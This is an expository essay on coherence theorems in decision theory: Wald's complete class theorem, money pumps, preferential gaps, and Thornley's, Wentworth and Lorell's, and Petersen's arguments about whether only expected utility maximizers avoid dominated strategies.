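One rule *dominates* another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. It *strictly dominates* the other if its risk is lower in every state. Suppose there are finitely many states, observations and actions, and the agent may choose among rules at random, for instance by tossing a coin. Then each condition on the left holds exactly when the one on the right does:

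| Condition on the rule | Equivalent condition |
|---|---|
| No rule dominates it | It is a Bayes rule for some prior that gives every state positive probability |
| No rule strictly dominates it | It is a Bayes rule for some prior, which may give some states probability zero |

Statisticians call a rule *admissible* if no rule dominates it. One direction of the first equivalence is easy to prove. If one rule dominates another, it has a lower average risk under any prior that gives every state positive probability, so the dominated rule can't be a Bayes rule for that prior.

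The argument fails if the prior gives some state zero probability. Someone who is certain that a part is sound will rate two rules equally if they differ only for cracked parts, even if one is much better for those parts.

Some writers misstate these conditions. Rougier uses priors that give every state positive probability, but requires only the number of states to be finite. *Complete Class* (Demski, 2018) also stated the theorem for such priors until a commenter called jessicata gave a counterexample with infinitely many actions. In it, you forecast the probability $p$ that a coin will land heads, and you lose $(1-p)^2$ if it does and $p^2$ if it doesn't. A forecast of 0 is admissible because every other forecast does worse on tails, but it is the best forecast only for someone who gives heads zero probability.

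In response, Demski changed the theorem to say that a rule is admissible if and only if it is a Bayes rule for *some* prior. The "if" direction of this version is false, and the person who is certain that the part is sound is a counterexample. He suspected, correctly, that his original version holds when there are finitely many actions.

The theorem is named after the idea of a *complete* class of rules, in which every rule outside the class is dominated by some rule inside it. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) proved that, under some weak conditions, for any rule that is not a Bayes rule for any prior, there is a Bayes rule whose risk is no higher in any state.

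A Bayes rule still isn't always better than an inadmissible one. Always shipping is admissible, but when a part is cracked, it does worse than the inadmissible rule of scrapping only unflagged parts. Rougier says that statisticians sometimes keep using a rule they know to be inadmissible, because they don't know which rule dominates it. He also notes that his advice never to use a dominated rule assumes that the better rule is about as easy to compute.

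### Hedging and mixing

From here it is easier to use payoffs, where higher numbers are better. An agent has three options and doesn't know which of two states is the true one.

| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

Neither A nor B dominates C, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them does, because the average payoff is then 5 in either state. No prior makes C best either. If state 1 has probability $p$, A is worth $10p$ and B is worth $10(1-p)$, so one of them is always worth at least 5.

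If we raise C's payoffs to (6, 6), both conclusions change. The average payoffs of any mixture of A and B add up to 10, so they can't both reach 6, and nothing dominates C. C is now also best for some priors, those for which

$$6 \ge 10p \quad\text{and}\quad 6 \ge 10(1-p),$$

which means that $p$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

The claim that the coin toss dominates the original C depends on how the agent values gambles. After the toss it holds either A or B, so it gets 10 or nothing instead of the 4 from C. If the payoffs were dollars, a cautious person could reasonably choose C. In Wald's setting they are utilities, so an even chance of 10 or 0 is worth 5. The theorem therefore assumes that the agent already maximizes expected utility when it knows the odds, and adds a reason to treat unknown odds the same way.

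### The prior as the slope of a line

We can plot each option as a point, with its payoff in state 1 on the horizontal axis and its payoff in state 2 on the vertical axis. If the agent can mix options, it can also reach the line segments between these points and everything those segments enclose. The available points then form a *convex* set, meaning that the line segment between any two of them stays within the set.

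Now take C at (6, 6). The points that are better than C in both states lie above it and to its right. They also form a convex set, and because C is undominated, the agent can't reach any of them. The separating hyperplane theorem says that we can always draw a straight line between two convex sets that don't overlap (with three states we would need a plane, and with more a hyperplane). Here the line must pass through C, and it has the equation

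$$p\,x + (1-p)\,y = 6.$$

The line can't slope upwards, because it would then cut through the region of better points. So neither $p$ nor $1-p$ is negative, and we can interpret them as probabilities. All the points on the line have the same expected utility, and every available point lies on or below it, so C is best for this prior.

The slope of the line is $-p/(1-p)$. At $p = 0.4$ it is −2/3, and the line runs from C to B. At $p = 0.6$ it is −3/2, and the line runs from C to A. Any slope in between also separates the two sets, so every prior from $p = 0.4$ to $p = 0.6$ fits. If C were at (4, 4), every downward-sloping line through it would leave A or B on the wrong side.

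Rougier uses the same picture but starts by fixing the prior, which determines the line's slope. He then slides the line until it just touches the available set. The point it touches is the best option for that prior.

The picture also shows why jessicata's example needs infinitely many actions. With finitely many actions, the available set has straight edges. If a vertical or horizontal line separates an undominated point from the better ones, we can tilt the line slightly without cutting into the set, so that both states get some probability. The possible forecasts for the coin form a curve that becomes flat at the forecast of 0, which leaves no room to tilt.

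### Goods in place of states

The axes can also stand for goods, in which case the slope is a price. Yudkowsky's fruit trader, Alice, starts with 8 apples and 1 orange and ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. Her first trade, 8 apples for 2 oranges, is worthwhile only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples. She then trades one orange for 2 apples, which is worthwhile only if an orange is worth at most 2 apples, so no single price makes both trades worthwhile.

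Yudkowsky claims that whenever no set of relative values fits Alice's trades, she could have rearranged them to get more of some fruit without getting less of any other. This is true if she can divide the trades. For example, suppose she stops after selling the first orange and has 2 apples and 2 oranges. If she had made only half of the first trade and skipped the second, she would have had 4 apples and 2 oranges.

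But suppose each offer is all-or-nothing. She could then end up with 8 apples and 1 orange, 10 apples and no oranges, or 3 oranges and no apples. No price fits her trades, but none of these outcomes dominates 2 of each. She is like an agent that chooses C at (4, 4) and has no coin. She also may not have made a mistake. If she needs two of each for a recipe, a utility function describes her, but the rate at which she should trade apples for oranges depends on how many of each she has.

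The hospital example works the same way if we count the patients that Robert saves at different ages as different goods. Suppose he gives up saving eight 70-year-olds to save two 10-year-olds. Elsewhere, he twice gives up saving one 10-year-old to save two 70-year-olds. Overall, he saves four fewer old people than if he had left the money where it was, and the same number of children.

Robert's options may also be too large to divide. In one of Yudkowsky's cases, he has $4 million left and can't afford a program that would save 15 lives for $5 million, so he saves 8 lives for $4 million. He pays $500,000 per life, although the larger program would cost about $333,000 per life. If he could buy an 80% chance of the larger program for $4 million, he would save 12 lives on average. But if nobody sells such chances, the set of results he can reach isn't convex, and he can do as well as possible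 without a consistent price per life. Yudkowsky accepts this exception and limits the claim to options that are small enough.

### Infinitely many states

The finite theorem doesn't carry over unchanged if there are infinitely many states. Suppose you measure a length with an instrument whose errors follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and your loss is the squared error of your estimate. Reporting the reading is admissible, but it isn't a Bayes rule for any prior. If your prior is a normal distribution around zero with variance 99, for instance, your best estimate is 99% of the reading, which reduces the average squared error from 1 to 0.99. As the prior's variance grows, the best estimate approaches the reading but never equals it.

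If you measure three or more unrelated lengths and judge your estimates by the sum of their squared errors, the rule of reporting each reading as your estimate is inadmissible. This result is known as Stein's paradox.

Allowing more kinds of prior restores the equivalence. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* uses priors that give every state at least an infinitesimal probability, which is greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. A rule is admissible exactly when it is best, among ordinary rules, for some prior of this kind. This also deals with jessicata's coin, because a forecast of 0 is better than any other ordinary forecast if heads has an infinitesimal probability.

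### A different prior for every problem

The theorem provides a prior for one choice from one set of options, but it doesn't guarantee that the same prior fits an agent's other choices. Suppose an agent chooses A over (6, 6) in one problem and B over (6, 6) in another. Neither choice is dominated, but the first fits only priors that give state 1 a probability of at least 0.6, and the second fits only priors that give it a probability of at most 0.4.

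If the agent makes both choices before it learns the state, and its payoffs are added together, it gets 10 in either state when it could have had 12, so the two choices together are dominated. To find such mistakes, we have to apply the theorem to the agent's whole policy, as Savage did when he treated a plan as a single act.

An agent can also make undominated choices without using a prior. In the comments on Demski's post, jessicata gave the example of Nash bargaining, in which two parties choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains. An agent could treat the two states as the parties. From A, B and (6, 6), it would choose (6, 6), which has a product of 36, and we could describe it as a Bayesian with $p$ between 0.4 and 0.6. If we raise A's payoff in state 1 to 20, the agent will toss a fair coin between A and B, since the average payoffs of 10 and 5 have a product of 50.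 The coin toss maximizes expected payoff only if $p = 1/3$, so we have to attribute a lower probability to the agent even though it has learned nothing about the states.

According to jessicata, the theorem shows that we can rationalize an undominated choice as Bayesian, not that a Bayesian procedure produced it. Demski largely agreed. The objection matters for predicting what an agent will do next, because a prior inferred from one problem may not apply to another.

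### Demski's defense

Demski nevertheless prefers complete-class theorems to the other foundations for expected utility. He thinks that Dutch books and money pumps are criticisms of what an agent would do in hypothetical games involving money, which aren't quite the decisions it faces. With a complete-class argument, we can criticize the decision itself by pointing to an alternative that is better in every state. This can also help the agent, since we can tell someone who has chosen (4, 4) to toss a coin instead.

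He also tries to drop some of the theorem's assumptions. A foundation for probability shouldn't start with the probabilities of observations, so he treats measurement errors as part of the state. "It is zero degrees and the thermometer reads one" is then a single state, and each state determines what the agent observes.

Demski avoids assuming a numerical loss by letting the agent rank its options, including lotteries over them, within each state and applying the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to each state separately. He then sketches a way to drop the independence and continuity axioms by making coin tosses part of the state and using a theorem of Marcus Pivato about separable preferences. His claim that independence then follows from admissibility is doubtful, because the maxmin agent that violated Savage's P2 never preferred a dominated bet. Separability means roughly that preferences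 about some states don't depend on what happens in the others, which is itself close to P2.

Deriving the utilities state by state creates another problem, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem lets us choose a different unit of utility in each state. If we double all the payoffs in state 1, A becomes (20, 0) and the better version of C becomes (12, 6). C is then best when $p$ is between 0.25 and about 0.43, although the agent's preferences within each state have not changed. We can therefore change the agent's apparent beliefs just by changing units. Wald's version avoids this because it starts with losses on a single scale for all states.

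### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem derives probabilities, but it assumes a real number for the value of each action in each state. Thornley objects that this presupposes completeness. When a commenter asked how his agents escape the theorem, he explained where the proof breaks down:

1. Without completeness, we can't get a utility function whose values are real numbers.
2. Without those numbers, we can't represent the agent's policy as a point.
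3. Without the point, we can't get the equation of a hyperplane that separates the available policies from the better ones.
4. Without the hyperplane, we can't read off a prior.

This is right about the proof, but the theorem requires completeness only within each state, where the agent must be able to rank everything it could get, including lotteries with known odds. The agent need not be able to compare A with B, which do better in different states. Gilboa and Samuelson's fund manager, who has only a range of probabilities, may have a preferential gap between A and B, and the theorem still applies to her. Whichever undominated option she chooses, it is best under some prior.

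The theorem doesn't apply to the woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, because no single number measures what the egg is worth to her. Demski points out that the proof also works if the axes are people instead of states. In that case, any undominated collective choice maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, a result similar to the economist John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism.

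The axes could also be the rankings that describe the woman's preferences. Suppose that on the first ranking the album scores 10, the egg 0, and the egg with a dollar 1. On the second, the album scores 0, the egg 10, and the egg with a dollar 11. If she can have any one of the three, only the egg without the dollar is dominated. The album has the highest weighted score if the first ranking's weight is at least 0.55, and the egg with the dollar does if that weight is at most 0.55.

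The geometric argument still applies to an agent whose preferences are incomplete because she has several utility functions. Her preferences remain incomplete, and the argument establishes only that an expected utility maximizer could have made the same undominated choice.

### The demand for a concrete agent

Several replies to Thornley asked what an agent with preferential gaps would do. One commenter said that pointing to agents outside the theorem's scope was, in the limit, like pointing to a rock, which has no preferences either. The commenter wanted an example of a "powerful, future-steering thing" that one can't view as a Bayesian and that doesn't follow dominated strategies. Thornley answered that a rock isn't a counterexample to completeness, because we can represent it as indifferent between everything. His own example was an arbitrarily powerful agent with a preferential gap. The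 commenter was not satisfied and asked how the agent would act in response to different observations.

Thornley and the commenter were asking for different things. Thornley described an agent's preferences, but Wald's theorem is about policies. If an agent can toss coins, and its preferences are incomplete because it has several utility functions, then every undominated policy it could follow is one that some expected utility maximizer could also follow. The commenter's challenge therefore has no answer for agents of this kind, even though these agents can still have incomplete preferences.

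Suppose the woman takes the album over the egg and a dollar on Monday, and on Tuesday takes an egg over a second album. Neither choice goes against her preferences. But she now has one egg and one album, and the opposite choice on both days would have left her with the same and a dollar more. If she keeps track of her choices and avoids such combinations, an observer could describe her whole policy by a single weighted sum.

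Other commenters thought this was all that mattered, since decision theory is about what an agent does, not how it represents its preferences internally. One suggested that an agent with gaps in its preferences that stays consistent with its past choices will, after enough choices, look as if its preferences were complete. Thornley agreed that this would happen given a wide enough variety of past choices, but said it might take a very long time or never happen.

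He also denied that coherence arguments can ignore preferences, because these arguments are supposed to predict that an agent will change its behavior to avoid dominated strategies. Suppose an agent keeps paying to trade ice cream flavors in a circle. It is wasting money and should stop if it cares about flavors, but it may be getting exactly what it wants if it cares about the sequence of trades. We can't predict whether it will stop until we say what its preferences are about. Once we do, we can also detect gaps in those preferences from outside by adding small bonuses.

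Thornley is right that the prediction needs this further information. As the other commenters point out, an agent with gaps may never act in a way that distinguishes it from one without them. But before it acts, its gaps leave open which of several utility functions its behavior will fit.

### Wald's theorem and the narrow definition

Wald's theorem meets the penalty definition. In the finite case, if an agent's rule is not best under any prior that gives every state positive probability, then another available rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The theorem therefore meets the broad definition too.

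The complete class theorem comes closer to the narrow definition than the other theorems on Arbital's list, because it connects dominated strategies directly with expected utility. The definition's wording doesn't settle whether a theorem may consider only agents with complete preferences. Thornley doesn't allow that restriction, so on his reading the theorem fails to meet the definition. If we allow it, the theorem qualifies, provided that we also grant its assumptions about known odds and apply it to the agent's policy as a whole. Satisfying Thornley would require a separate argument that agents with preferential gaps are liable to pursue dominated strategies, which money pumps for completeness are meant to provide.

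## Attempts to prove that only expected utility maximizers avoid dominated strategies

After describing someone who pays to end up back where they started, Arbital suggests that we might be able to prove a general theorem that an agent whose behavior fits no "consistent global preference ordering" must be following dominated strategies. This theorem would not meet the narrow definition, because an agent can have a consistent ordering of outcomes without maximizing expected utility. To meet that definition, a proof has to show that violating any one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) leads to a loss.

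### Omohundro's derivation

Steve Omohundro seems to have made the first attempt in the AI literature, in 2007. Thornley quotes him as offering the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". In one of his examples, a traveller prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so will waste a lot of time on taxi rides.

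Thornley's main objection is that Omohundro ignores completeness. The taxi rides are an argument against cycles of strict preference, but preferences can violate transitivity without forming a cycle. For example, a traveller might prefer San Jose to Berkeley and Berkeley to San Francisco, but have a preferential gap between San Jose and San Francisco. Transitive preferences can also have gaps. A traveller who prefers San Jose to Berkeley, and has a gap between San Francisco and each of the other two, satisfies transitivity but has no complete ranking of the three cities.

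Omohundro also ignores continuity, and an agent can violate that axiom alone without any obvious loss. For example, an agent might always minimize its chance of death and consider money only to break ties. If it picks the best plan at the start of a finite series of choices, the rest of that plan remains the best available at every later step it might reach, so it has no reason to pay to undo its choices. It might spend a fortune to avoid a tiny risk of death, but it gets some safety in return.

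No ordinary utility function represents this agent, so it is a counterexample to the narrow claim even though it has no preferential gaps. One commenter on Thornley's essay also doubted that violations of continuity are generally exploitable, and pointed to a 2020 paper by Russell and Isaacs that replaces single utilities with ordered lists of utilities, compared like words in a dictionary. Gustafsson offers a money pump for continuity, but any pump that works on this agent must use a broader definition of loss than ending up with something the agent ranks lower.

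Omohundro described his argument for independence as a simpler variant of a 1987 argument by the economist Jerry Green. Thornley found Omohundro's version too quick to follow. He also noted that Green assumed all the other axioms and claimed to give independence "only a qualified bolstering".

### The Allais switch

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* contains a clearer argument for independence. Yudkowsky adapts four gambles from the economist Maurice Allais:

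| Gamble | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | – | 100% | – |
| 1B | 90% | – | 10% |
| 2A | – | 50% | 50% |
| 2B | 45% | – | 55% |

Most people prefer 1A to 1B, but 2B to 2A. The second pair is just a half chance of playing the first, so this pattern violates independence. If nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires

$$u(1\text{M}) > 0.9\,u(5\text{M}),$$

while the second requires $0.45\,u(5\text{M}) > 0.5\,u(1\text{M})$, which is the opposite.

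Yudkowsky turns the violation into a loss by imagining a switch set to A. In a minute he will toss a coin. If it lands heads, you get nothing. If it lands tails, you play 1A or 1B, depending on the switch. Before the toss you are in effect choosing between 2A and 2B, so you pay a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin then lands tails, you face 1A or 1B, so you pay another penny to move the switch back. You would have done better to leave the switch alone, even if the coin had landed heads, because you would still have wasted the first penny.

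The argument works only if you don't look ahead. If you know you will want to switch back after tails, you can avoid a dominated strategy by keeping the first penny and staying with 2A, since paying it would gain you nothing. You can also avoid one by paying the first penny, resolving to leave the switch at B, and doing so.

Someone who looks ahead but can't keep a resolution can still lose money to a different set of offers. Suppose moving the switch to B is free, moving it back costs a penny, and sealing it at B also costs a penny. This person will pay for the seal to keep themselves from moving the switch back, although they could have left it at B for free. Only someone who sticks to a plan avoids this loss, and after tails that person has to keep a gamble when they would rather have a certain million. So the Allais switch is an argument against violating independence, but its strength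 depends on whether people who violate it can act on an earlier plan against their present preference.

Yudkowsky considers the excuse that people value the feeling of certainty. He accepts that someone might, but doubts that a minute of it is worth much compared with the possible extra 4 million dollars. He calculates that you should choose B both times if the extra money would improve your life at least a ninth as much as the first million.

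### Adding money pumps to the complete-class theorem

In the discussion of Thornley's essay, a critic tried to prove the missing theorem. The critic argued that anyone with circular preferences will pay a penny at each step of the circle. If an agent can't compare two goods, the critic would swap them in whichever direction helps complete a circle, and the agent, having no preference, shouldn't object. The critic concluded that the agent must have complete and transitive preferences to avoid these losses, and that the complete-class theorem then shows it must maximize expected utility.

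Even if both pumps worked, they would establish only a complete and transitive ranking. Wald's theorem also assumes numerical losses and an agent that averages them when it knows the odds. The critic would still need pumps for independence and continuity, or some other source for the numbers.

Thornley replied that the first pump rules out only cycles. Another commenter tried to extend it to an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. Starting with C, this agent pays a dollar for B and another dollar for A. It then accepts a dollar to go back to C, because it prefers C plus a dollar to A, and so ends up where it started with one dollar less. Thornley accepted this pump, but it fails if the agent has a preferential gap between A and C instead of being indifferent, because a dollar may then not be enough to make it trade A for C.

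A third commenter suggested starting with a choice between A and C. If the agent takes C, it can pay a penny for B and another for A, which leaves it with A and two pennies less than if it had chosen A immediately. An agent that foresees this will choose A at the start, even if A costs a penny. Without the later offers, it might well have taken C for nothing, so it is in effect paying a penny to avoid having more options.

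Thornley was inclined to call this behavior irrational but denied that it was dominated, because the agent never settles for something it likes less than another available option. The third commenter's pump does work on agents without foresight, and Thornley had already become less confident that we should assume foresight when predicting what advanced AI will do. He therefore allowed that there may be a reason to expect transitive preferences. He credited considerations against this conclusion to the philosopher Adam Bales, whose view of money pumps differs somewhat from his own.

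These examples fit Suzumura's consistency condition, which is weaker than transitivity. It forbids any cycle of "at least as good as" rankings that contains a strict preference. The agent that is indifferent between A and C violates it, while the agent with a preferential gap between them does not. Bradley (2015) argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rationality requires this condition but neither completeness nor transitivity.

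### The money pump for completeness

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a simple money pump for preferential gaps in 1997, and Gustafsson later discussed it. Let A be a Fabergé egg and a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B a lost wedding album. The owner of A prefers it to A−, and has a preferential gap between B and each of the other two. She can exchange A for B and, if she does, can then exchange B for A−. She knows about both offers in advance. Neither exchange goes against her preferences, but if she makes both, she has lost a dollar.

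The pizza eater's preferences required him to accept each trade, whereas hers only permit it. If she tosses a coin for each choice, she makes both trades a quarter of the time. She is therefore liable to pursue a dominated strategy, unless something about the way she chooses prevents it.

In 2022 Gustafsson proposed a version in which she is supposed to be unable to avoid a loss. His argument starts with the last choice, between B and A−. She doesn't prefer B, so taking A− can't be irrational at that point. He assumes *decision-tree separability*, meaning that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, so it makes no difference that she once had A. But making both exchanges is irrational, and he also assumes that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice. The irrational choice must then be the first one, so rationality requires her to keep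 A whenever the alternative is a later choice between A− and B. Gustafsson uses this requirement to build a longer sequence in which an agent with gaps has to accept a loss.

A commenter on Thornley's essay objected to one step of that sequence, where the agent can take B or go on to a choice between A and a slightly worse B. According to Gustafsson, the agent must take B. Suppose B is a banana, A is an apple, and you can't compare them. If you go on, you will get the apple or, if you choose badly, a slightly worse banana. It seems odd that this risk should require you to take the first banana, however unlikely you are to choose badly. If you were indifferent between the fruits, even a small risk could make the banana the better choice, but it need not do so when there is a gap in your preferences between them.

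Gustafsson's premise is that past options are irrelevant to what is *rational*. Forecasting an AI's behavior requires a different premise, that the AI's actual choices don't depend on past options. An engineer could make this premise false by giving the AI a memory and a rule for using it.

### Thornley's policy

Thornley proposes such a rule, under which the agent never chooses anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. The owner of the egg can exchange A for the album, but must then keep the album rather than trade it for A−. This isn't a sacrifice, because she doesn't prefer A− to the album.

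Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy could force it to take C against its preference only if C was worse than B and the policy forbade B for being worse than A. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A. But an agent that foresaw that both remaining options were worse than A would have taken A.

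If chance plays no role, there is also a shorter proof that the agent can avoid dominated outcomes. The agent lists every outcome it could reach and picks one as its goal, making sure that it prefers none of the others to it. At least one such outcome exists if the list is finite and the agent's strict preferences contain no cycles. Each step towards the goal may remove outcomes from the list but can't add any, so the agent never has to pass up anything it prefers to its goal.

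A commenter pointed out that even an agent with circular preferences can avoid every money pump by refusing whichever trade would complete it. But the pizza eater would then have to refuse a topping he prefers to the one he has, because for every topping on his list there is another he likes better. The owner of the egg can get the same protection without refusing a preferred option.

The policy needed a correction for uncertainty. Suppose you turn down 40 dollars for an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, get nothing, and are then offered 39 dollars. Both 39 dollars and nothing are worse than the 40 you turned down, so the original policy forbids you to choose either. When a commenter raised a similar case, Thornley limited the policy to situations where no uncertainty has been resolved since you turned down the earlier option. The revised policy lets you take the 39 dollars, and you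 end up with less than you could have had because of bad luck, not because of your preferences.

Another commenter overstated the effect of the policy in thinking that the agent would satisfy completeness whenever it faced a decision for the second time. An agent that once took A over B must afterwards treat A as better than a slightly worse version of B. But it can still choose either way between A and a slightly better version of B, so turning down B once leaves most of the gap in its preferences.

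The policy also uses memory, and one commenter asked whether the agent could use that memory better. An agent that maximizes a fixed utility function doesn't have to remember what it turned down, but it needs a consistent score for everything. Another commenter observed that such scores take a lot of resources to produce and that people who try to give them are inconsistent. Which agent uses fewer resources presumably depends on how many things it has to compare and how often it trades. The first commenter added that a sheep can't turn down being eaten by a wolf, although this is also true of a sheep with complete preferences.

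### Would an agent fill its own gaps?

John Wentworth once thought that an agent with preferential gaps could protect itself by trading only for things it strictly prefers. That policy works against Chang's pump, but Thornley noticed that it fails when the last item offered is better than the one the agent starts with. An agent that starts with the egg will refuse to exchange it for the album, and so will miss a later chance to exchange the album for the egg and a dollar.

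In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell reached the opposite conclusion, that agents with gaps have an incentive to fill them. They model such an agent as two people, John and David, who share a pizza and exchange it only if both agree. John's utilities are 2 for mushroom, 1 for anchovy and 3 for pepperoni, and David's are 1, 3 and 2. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any exchange of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any exchange of anchovy for pepperoni.

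Suppose that a quarter of the time they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and the rest of the time they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. They can sign a contract in advance to give up these vetoes:

| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average utility | John's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
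| John gives up his; David gives up his with probability 1/3 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

The second contract is bad for David because he loses anchovy too often. The third keeps the chance of anchovy at 3/4 and only replaces mushroom with pepperoni, so both gain.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that this trick is available whenever an agent prefers one state to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. They show that if no three states are related in this way, the states can be sorted into groups of tied states and the groups ranked. Each group's rank then serves as a utility. This utility function is defined over finitely many outcomes, so it leaves open how the agent compares gambles.

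They list several weaknesses themselves. John and David ignore the future when they trade, yet plan ahead when they sign the contract. The two also have to agree about which offers are likely. A commenter added that contracts can be costly to make, and that bargaining can fail when the parties have private information.

In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley blamed the veto rather than the gaps in preference. He proposed the *Caprice Rule*, which says that an agent with several utility functions should reject a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on all of those functions and better on at least one. The agent may choose freely among the rest. An agent that follows this rule and knows which trades it will be offered will trade the egg for the album, then the album for the egg and a dollar, without having to rank the album against the egg.

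If the agent doesn't expect the later offer, it may keep the egg and miss the dollar. Thornley points out that it then won't know it has missed anything, so the loss gives it no reason to change. Complete preferences wouldn't necessarily help, since an agent that slightly prefers the egg to the album would also keep the egg.

A designer who knows more than the agent might still want to fill the gaps in its preferences beforehand. Thornley accepts this but considers it a different result from the traditional coherence argument, in which the agent changes its own behavior to avoid losses. The designer also has to know which offers are more likely. Suppose that half the time exchanging A for B will lead to a better A, and the other half exchanging B for A will lead to a better B. Whether the designer makes the agent prefer A or B, the agent will miss an improvement half the time.

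Thornley concedes that an agent may be indifferent to completing its preferences. It has a reason to resist changes that would make it choose things it now disprefers, but filling a preference gap doesn't do that. His reply therefore removes a supposed pressure to fill gaps, but doesn't show that the gaps will last.

### Dominance when the offers are uncertain

Wentworth answered that real agents rarely know which trades they will get. Suppose the woman has the egg, and someone offers her the album for it. If she accepts, there is a 50% chance that someone else will offer her the egg and a dollar for the album. So she is choosing between keeping the egg and taking a gamble that yields either the album or the egg and a dollar. Thornley thinks she may reasonably have no preference between these options, and so may keep the egg.

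A commenter thought this was a mistake. The gamble gives her something better than the egg half the time, and something she can't compare with the egg the other half. It never gives her anything she considers worse. Thornley replied that a rule that told her to prefer every gamble like this would lead to circular preferences:

| Option | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Album | Album | Album |
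| First gamble | Album minus $1 | Egg plus $1 |
| Egg | Egg | Egg |
| Second gamble | Egg minus $1 | Album plus $1 |

If her gaps are wide enough that a change of a dollar or two doesn't close them, each option is better than the one below it on one side of the coin and incomparable to it on the other. The second gamble compares with the album in the same way, which completes a cycle. The commenter's standard is therefore too strong for anyone with such gaps. It is safer to say that one option dominates another only if it is *at least as good* in every state and better in some state.

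Stochastic dominance is a different principle, which compares options by their chances of yielding various outcomes instead of state by state. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which contains the album, and someone adds a dollar to the second box. However the coin lands, she can't compare the contents of the two boxes. But the second box gives her the same chances of getting the egg or the album as the first, plus a dollar. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that rationality requires her to prefer the second box in such cases. She can do so and keep the gaps in her preferences, because the second box has a higher expected utility on every utility function that describes her.

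Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) derives conditions under which agents with incomplete preferences avoid sequences of actions that foreseeably leave them worse off. The results don't depend on how large or complicated the decision tree is. The article calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if it also never accepts a sure loss voluntarily or gives up a sure gain. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent compares whole plans and chooses among those that are acceptable when it decides.

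Thornley's critics had worried about *trammelling*, where an agent's past choices gradually restrict what it can do until it behaves as if its preferences were complete. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the proposal just moves all of the trammelling to the beginning. The objection has some merit, because an agent that picks a complete plan at the start also settles the choices that gaps in its preferences left open, so its later behavior may well fit a single utility function. But this doesn't refute Petersen's result, which concerns losses and not how the agent looks to an observer.

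### A toy theorem without trades

Wentworth and Lorell tried a different approach in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), which involves no traders or money pumps. The world is always in some state, the agent acts, and its action determines the next state with certainty. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in each state at each time. Only the final state matters. Given values for the final states, we can work backwards to calculate the best result that the agent can still reach from any earlier state $S$:

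$$V_t(S) = \max_{S'} V_{t+1}(S'),$$

where $S'$ ranges over the states it can reach next. An optimal policy always moves to a state with the highest such value.

The theorem is that some policies are optimal only if all final states have the same value, in which case every policy is optimal. For example, suppose the agent can reach every state from every other but always stays where it is. Staying in a state is optimal only if no final state is better than it. For this to be true of every state, they must all be equally good.

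More generally, suppose an agent can reach either X or Y from two starting points, and it chooses X from one and Y from the other. If its policy is optimal, X and Y must have the same value. If a chain of such conflicts connects all the final states, the policy is optimal only in the trivial case where they all have the same value. Otherwise, it is also optimal for some nontrivial utility function. The condition is demanding, because a policy with many conflicts may still be optimal for a utility function that just divides the final states into good and bad ones.

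The theorem does not establish the narrow claim, as we can see by giving the woman with the egg and the album a single choice. What she can get depends on what she starts with:

| She starts with | She can end with | She chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | Egg or album | Egg |
| Album | Egg, album, or egg and $1 | Album |
| Egg and $1 | Egg, album, or egg and $1 | Egg and $1 |

The first two rows require the egg and the album to have equal value, and the last two require the same of the album and the egg plus a dollar. So her policy is optimal only if all three are equally good. But in every row, she prefers none of the available alternatives to what she chose. The theorem shows that no useful utility function over final states fits her choices, but it doesn't follow that she lost anything.

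A loss does appear if each starting point is equally likely and she has to choose her policy before she knows which one she will get. She could plan to take the album if she starts with the egg, and to take the egg plus a dollar if she starts with the album. Compared with her original policy, this replaces a one-third chance of the egg with a one-third chance of the egg plus a dollar, and leaves her chance of the album unchanged. John and David's contract works the same way. To criticize her, we have to judge her whole policy in advance, and in that case she can avoid the loss by following the Caprice Rule.

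Several commenters on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* objected to its assumptions. One thought that assuming values over outcomes begged most of the question, since coherence theorems usually start with preferences and have to derive utilities. Another pointed out that the theorem is trivial if the agent always starts in the same place and paths never meet again after they split, because the agent's actions are then the only way to reach the place where it ends up. Wentworth accepted this second objection as technically correct.

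The theorem also depends on what counts as part of a state. A policy that enters prize room A from the front door and prize room B from the side door looks inconsistent if the state includes only the room. The inconsistency disappears if the state also includes the door, because "room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are then different final states. Wentworth replied that the theorem has substance only when many steps pass without anything the agent cares about happening. This supports Wentworth and Lorell's modest conclusion that agents pursuing distant goals have to act more consistently than agents that care about each step along the way.

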